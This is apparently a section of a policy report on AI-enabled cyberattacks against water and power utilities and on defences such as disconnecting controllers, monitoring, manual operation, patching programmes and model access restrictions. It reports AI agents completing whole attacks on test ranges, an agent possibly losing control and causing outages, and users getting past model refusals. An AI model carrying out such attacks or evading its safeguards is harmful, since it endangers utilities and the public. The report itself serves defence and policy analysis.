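Deterrence works less well against smaller attacks. In the utility models, the attackers deliberately keep the damage below the level that would bring full-scale retaliation. If Iran was behind the 2026 attacks on American water systems, as the best evidence suggests, the threat of retaliation did not prevent them. Those attacks fell far short of a national emergency, which is consistent with a state holding back from anything larger.

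Deterrence also depends on the attacker having something to lose. A criminal gang or extremist group may not expect the US to find it, and a state at war may already be under attack. So far, the groups with the least to fear have also lacked the skill to cause a large blackout. AI would increase the risk most if it gave them that skill. GovAI does not dispute this danger, but argues that AI this capable would also give such groups easier ways to do comparable harm, so safeguards are needed before a grid attack becomes feasible.

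The threat of retaliation cannot prevent accidents. Nakasone suggested that a state with access to systems essential to food or water supplies might lose control of an AI agent and cause an outage nobody had ordered. The experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Spies could trigger it while only exploring a network, and states explore networks far more often than they sabotage them. None of the nine risk models covers accidents, because each is based on an attacker who intends to steal, extort or disrupt.

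### Inputs that the 2026 results have overtaken

The clearest case is the level of AI capability assumed in the utility models, which Murray and colleagues set in October 2025. The best systems they considered then solved 55% of the Cybench puzzles and 12.5% of the BountyBench problems. Exploits developed by Claude Mythos made the simulated experts' view that AI could not help with sophisticated exploits outdated in April 2026. The models' results for an AI that solves every problem are now probably a better guide than those for the "current" AI of 2025.

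AI agents have completed whole attacks on AISI's test ranges without human help since the International AI Safety Report 2026 stated that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". TechInformed's *AI Still Can't Run Reliable End-to-End Cyberattacks Without Humans, Report Finds* quotes that statement, but its headline no longer describes what models can do.

Progress on only some steps can greatly change an estimate. In the toy model at the start of this section, suppose three of the five steps are on the office network and two are in the control system. If AI raises the success rate of each office step from 40% to 90% and leaves the others at 40%, the whole attack succeeds 11.7% of the time, more than 11 times as often as before. Further progress on office networks would then add little, and the risk would depend mainly on the control-system steps. Booz Allen's laboratory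 trial suggests that AI has improved at those steps too, though no defenders were trying to stop it in the trial.

The 2026 results also suggest that attacking many targets could take less skilled labour, since attackers would not need a team for every utility's office network if agents can do much of the work in parallel. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's hardest range for $168, so 60 such networks would cost about $10,000. But real networks have defenders, and no published test has required agents to stay hidden in dozens of networks and then act on all of them at once. GovAI identified the capacity to do this as the main constraint.

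Other inputs to these estimates have changed much less. Faster hacking does not change the cost of a day without power or the time it takes to replace a transformer. Tests on cyber ranges also do not show whether a government would risk a war.

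## Evidence on protecting infrastructure from AI-led attacks

No publicly documented AI-led attack has reached a utility's equipment, so the evidence on defence comes from other attacks and from laboratory tests of AI agents. Much of this evidence should still apply to AI-led attacks, because neither an AI agent nor a person can reach a disconnected controller. AI mainly changes how fast an attacker works and how many targets one attacker can try. Some defensive measures are supported only by expert advice, and several government programmes from 2026 are too new to judge.

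### Keeping intruders away from controllers

The clearest lesson of the July 2026 attacks on American water systems is to take controllers off the internet. CISA found that the most common targets were programmable logic controllers connected directly to a cellular modem, according to *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (SecureWorld, 2026). Many had no firewall or gateway in between (Paganini, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, 2026). Anyone who found such a modem could try to connect to the controller. Taking the controller off the internet removes this first step of the attack, and staff who need remote access can use a protected gateway instead.

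CISA counted only exposed systems, so its figures don't show how much safer the others were. An attacker who can't reach a controller directly can still try to get in through the office network, as the models did in Booz Allen's laboratory. Utilities may also have connections they don't know about. CISA (2026) warned that operators and suppliers had installed cellular modems that might not appear in a utility's records. If one contractor set up many utilities the same way, a single mistake could expose them all.

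Strong authentication stops an intruder who can reach the equipment but has no valid password. At Monterrey, an attempt to open the gateway with a list of passwords failed, but Booz Allen's models got much of their access through default passwords. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that on some American water controllers, the attackers turned on password protection themselves and locked the owners out. Passwords don't help if the equipment also accepts commands from anyone on its network.

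Some controllers have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their program when set to "run", and an AI agent on the network cannot turn it. The FBI and EPA recommend using these switches but cite no test of them. They also advise checking the program first, because the switch would protect a malicious program too.

### Slowing and noticing an intruder

Network separation puts another barrier between the office computers and the controllers. In Booz Allen's laboratory, such barriers slowed the models but often failed to stop them. A single gateway there, connected to 14 devices, could have undone much of the separation.

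The delay helps most when staff monitor the network, because otherwise it only postpones the damage. In the earlier example, where staff have a 10% chance each hour of catching an intruder, a 16-minute attack has a 97% chance of going unnoticed. If barriers add ten hours, that chance falls to 34%.

OT monitoring can look for unusual commands, new connections or changes to a controller's program. Watching the operators' screens is not enough. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a federal advisory saying that Iranian hackers had altered controllers so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without setting off an alarm. Comparing the running program with a trusted copy is more reliable. The FBI and EPA report that at least one organisation attacked in July found altered program files after noticing discrepancies at several sites.

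That case shows such comparisons can reveal tampering, but not how quickly they would catch an AI agent. In Booz Allen's laboratory, security software flagged some of the models' activity, but no defenders were there to respond. In Poland, protection software automatically stopped a data-erasing program at a heating plant, which is better evidence that defenses could stop an attack that takes minutes.

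### Keeping the service running

Safety equipment that is fully independent of the controller, such as the water tank's cut-off switch, can still prevent damage if an intruder takes over the controller. Unit 42's account of attackers rewriting safety instructions and weakening alarms shows the danger of relying on one controller for both operation and protection. The account does not establish how often independent devices have prevented damage.

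Manual operation is the protection best supported by evidence from real attacks. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities kept running by switching to manual control. The FBI and EPA also found that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could make that switch. Some utilities still reported flooding or a loss of pressure, although CISA said in August that no attack had caused significant disruption.

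In Braham, Minnesota, which has about 1,700 residents, workers noticed a fault in the well that fills the water tower. They cut off the affected equipment, loaded a backup and got the plant running again in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days, so nobody lost service. In Plymouth, also in Minnesota, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. They disconnected the controllers from the cellular network and ran the sites by hand.

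The backup and the stored water would have been just as useful if an AI had chosen the attack. However, manual operation takes a lot of labor to sustain. If someone had to spend half an hour at each of 16 sites every four hours, two people would have to be on duty at all times, which takes more than eight full-time workers. Manual operation may also be impossible where equipment has to react within seconds.

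### Anthropic's work with a national laboratory

A utility could learn more about these measures by running the same attack with and without each one. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has tried using AI to speed up such tests. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water-treatment plant. PNNL wrote software that gave Claude ready-made tools and let researchers describe an attack in ordinary language. Defenders could then change the plant's protection and run the attack again.

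PNNL estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. In one run, a supplied tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known method. This flexibility makes the imitation more realistic, but it would also help attackers.

Anthropic calls the work a proof of concept. The time saved is PNNL's own estimate, and Anthropic does not report how many weaknesses the tests revealed or whether any utility fixed them. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025, so newer models would probably need less help. Even with faster tests, utilities would still have to pay for repairs and find a safe time to make them.

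### Why finding flaws is not enough

Anthropic's largest defensive effort is Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so that they can find flaws in important software. The company also reports flaws in open-source software to the people who maintain it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of this work, which on 2 November showed how few findings had led to a fix:

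| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report every flaw that reviewers have confirmed.

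The security company VulnCheck was harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its review of Anthropic's public ledger. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total but marked only 15 more as fixed.

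Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the two counts of fixes differ because the 629 include fixes that maintainers released but the ledger did not mark "fixed". He adds that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to criticise a competing source. Even by Anthropic's higher figure, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

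Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 from Anthropic. He found that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe a vulnerability and confirmed six as low severity. AI could also write the fixes, but *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) found this unreliable. It tested two leading models on repairing six complex flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the software worked.

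A released fix protects a utility only once the utility installs it. The flaws on Anthropic's dashboard include one in open62541, a free library for communication between industrial machines. A manufacturer that uses the library has to add the fix to its own product and test it, and each plant then has to install the update. If a plant stops for maintenance every six months, the average wait for an update released at a random time is three months. Installing it sooner could mean interrupting the water or power supply, and old equipment may no longer receive updates.

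Meanwhile, attackers can study the update to work out which flaw it repairs, according to experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026). One of them, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, says AI could also help defenders by making it affordable to design protection for equipment so rare that only a dozen units exist. This is plausible, but he gave no example of a utility that had done it.

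Patching would not have prevented many of the July attacks. The attackers did not need an unknown software flaw to change exposed controllers, so a utility might have installed every update and still lost control of its pumps.

### Restricting what models will do

AI companies can train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or ban customers who misuse it. These measures stop some attempts. In Booz Allen's office-network trial, for example, OpenAI's general model refused to carry out a stealthy attack. But determined users can get around these measures. AISI did so with GPT-5.5, and the spies Anthropic detected in 2025 did so with Claude.

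It is hard to block attackers from using a model without also blocking defenders. A request for a script that reads values from a PLC could come from an engineer or an intruder, and the scripts in the Siemens attacks resembled ordinary monitoring tools. If a model refuses such requests from everyone, a utility cannot use it to test its own network.

Companies can instead reserve the riskiest abilities for customers they have vetted. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model to selected organisations, and that in October 2026 it reorganised its special access for cybersecurity into three tiers. Limited access gives trusted defenders a head start, but the value of that head start depends on how many flaws they fix before attackers get a comparable model. The slow progress on open-source fixes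 suggests that much of it is wasted.

The restrictions may also favour large companies. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits to more than 150 companies and the US government, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. Even if a small water utility had free access to such a model, it would be less likely than a large company to have staff who could use it.

Open-weight models are harder to restrict because users can run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot filter requests or ban accounts. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro safer by removing cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to only 81%, still far above the previous version's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

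The reduction could matter more in a long attack. If an attack had five steps, each as hard as an average problem on the test, the chance of completing all five would fall from 61% to 35%. The reduction would matter much less if the attacker could retry. The model's score is still high, which suggests that much of its hacking ability comes from general skill at programming and reasoning. Moonshot would struggle to remove that skill without making the model less useful to everyone.

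Moonshot released the weights in November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train the model on the missing material or give it the relevant manuals to read. Restrictions on American models don't stop an attacker from choosing this one, but they can still slow down less skilled attackers, and they let companies detect misuse of the models they host, as Anthropic did in the 2025 espionage case.

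### Gold Eagle and other government support

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to speed up repairs of software flaws. It collects reports of flaws from government and industry, identifies the most urgent and coordinates the fixes. It uses advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to S&P Global (2026). The 2 June executive order behind it also directs federal agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools.

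Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. At the launch, the administration had not named the agency that would run it or explained how it would protect sensitive data. S&P Global's account of the launch gives no budget. Reports from the first days were too early to include results. The useful measure will be how many utilities install fixes sooner than they otherwise would have. In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a broader effort, but the announcement does not show that protection has improved.

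Other programmes offer utilities direct help:

- The Water Watch Center, launched in August, helps rural water utilities find free cybersecurity support. Utilities in 26 states had signed up by late November, and more than 100 systems had contacted the centre, according to Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*.
- Project Watershed 250 gives water utilities in Texas free AI tools, simulated attacks and outside experts, as Abdullahi (2026), in *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses*, describes. The pilot began at the end of August and lasts six months, so its final results are not due until about the end of February 2027.
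- The American Public Power Association assesses the security of local electric utilities with money from the Department of Energy. It rates their programmes as gold, platinum or diamond.
- The EPA announced $11.75 million for ten projects at midsize and large water systems. The money covers extreme weather as well as cyberattacks.

The Water Watch Center's figures show demand for help but not whether the utilities became safer. One hundred systems make up less than 0.1% of the country's public water systems. The EPA grants average almost $1.2 million per project, which could pay for substantial work, but they exclude small systems like Braham's.

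### Mandatory rules and who would pay

Critics of voluntary guidance can point to the timing of the July attacks. Federal agencies had warned in April that Iranian hackers were exploiting PLCs, and they updated the warning on 22 July. A wave of attacks on exposed controllers began five days later. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Sabin that guidance would not keep pace with attackers while defence depended on slow budgets and legislation.

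The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, wants a binding federal directive that requires basic OT security. American regulators can already set mandatory cybersecurity rules for the power grid and pipelines, but the law on drinking water gives the EPA no such power, according to *Iran-Linked Hackers Are Targeting America's Water Systems* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState. In 2023 the EPA tried to make states check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

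The main objection to mandates is that small utilities cannot afford them. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, wrote that many small towns have no dedicated cybersecurity staff and little money to spare. A $50,000 upgrade would cost about $29 per resident in Braham, compared with 10 cents in a city of 500,000. A fine for failing to comply would leave the town with even less money for the upgrade.

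The objection is weaker for the cheapest measures. Changing a default password takes staff time but no new equipment, and the same may be true of disconnecting an unneeded modem. A rule limited to such steps would address the weakness that attackers used most often in July. It would still require utilities to find connections they don't know about, and some would need outside help.

Easterly proposed at least $3 billion in new cybersecurity grants for state and local governments, partly to replace old water controls and strengthen manual operation. If all of it went to public water systems, each would get about $20,000 on average. She also wants manufacturers to build secure settings into their equipment, so small-town operators don't have to be security experts. That would shift some of the cost away from small towns but would not protect the controllers they already own.
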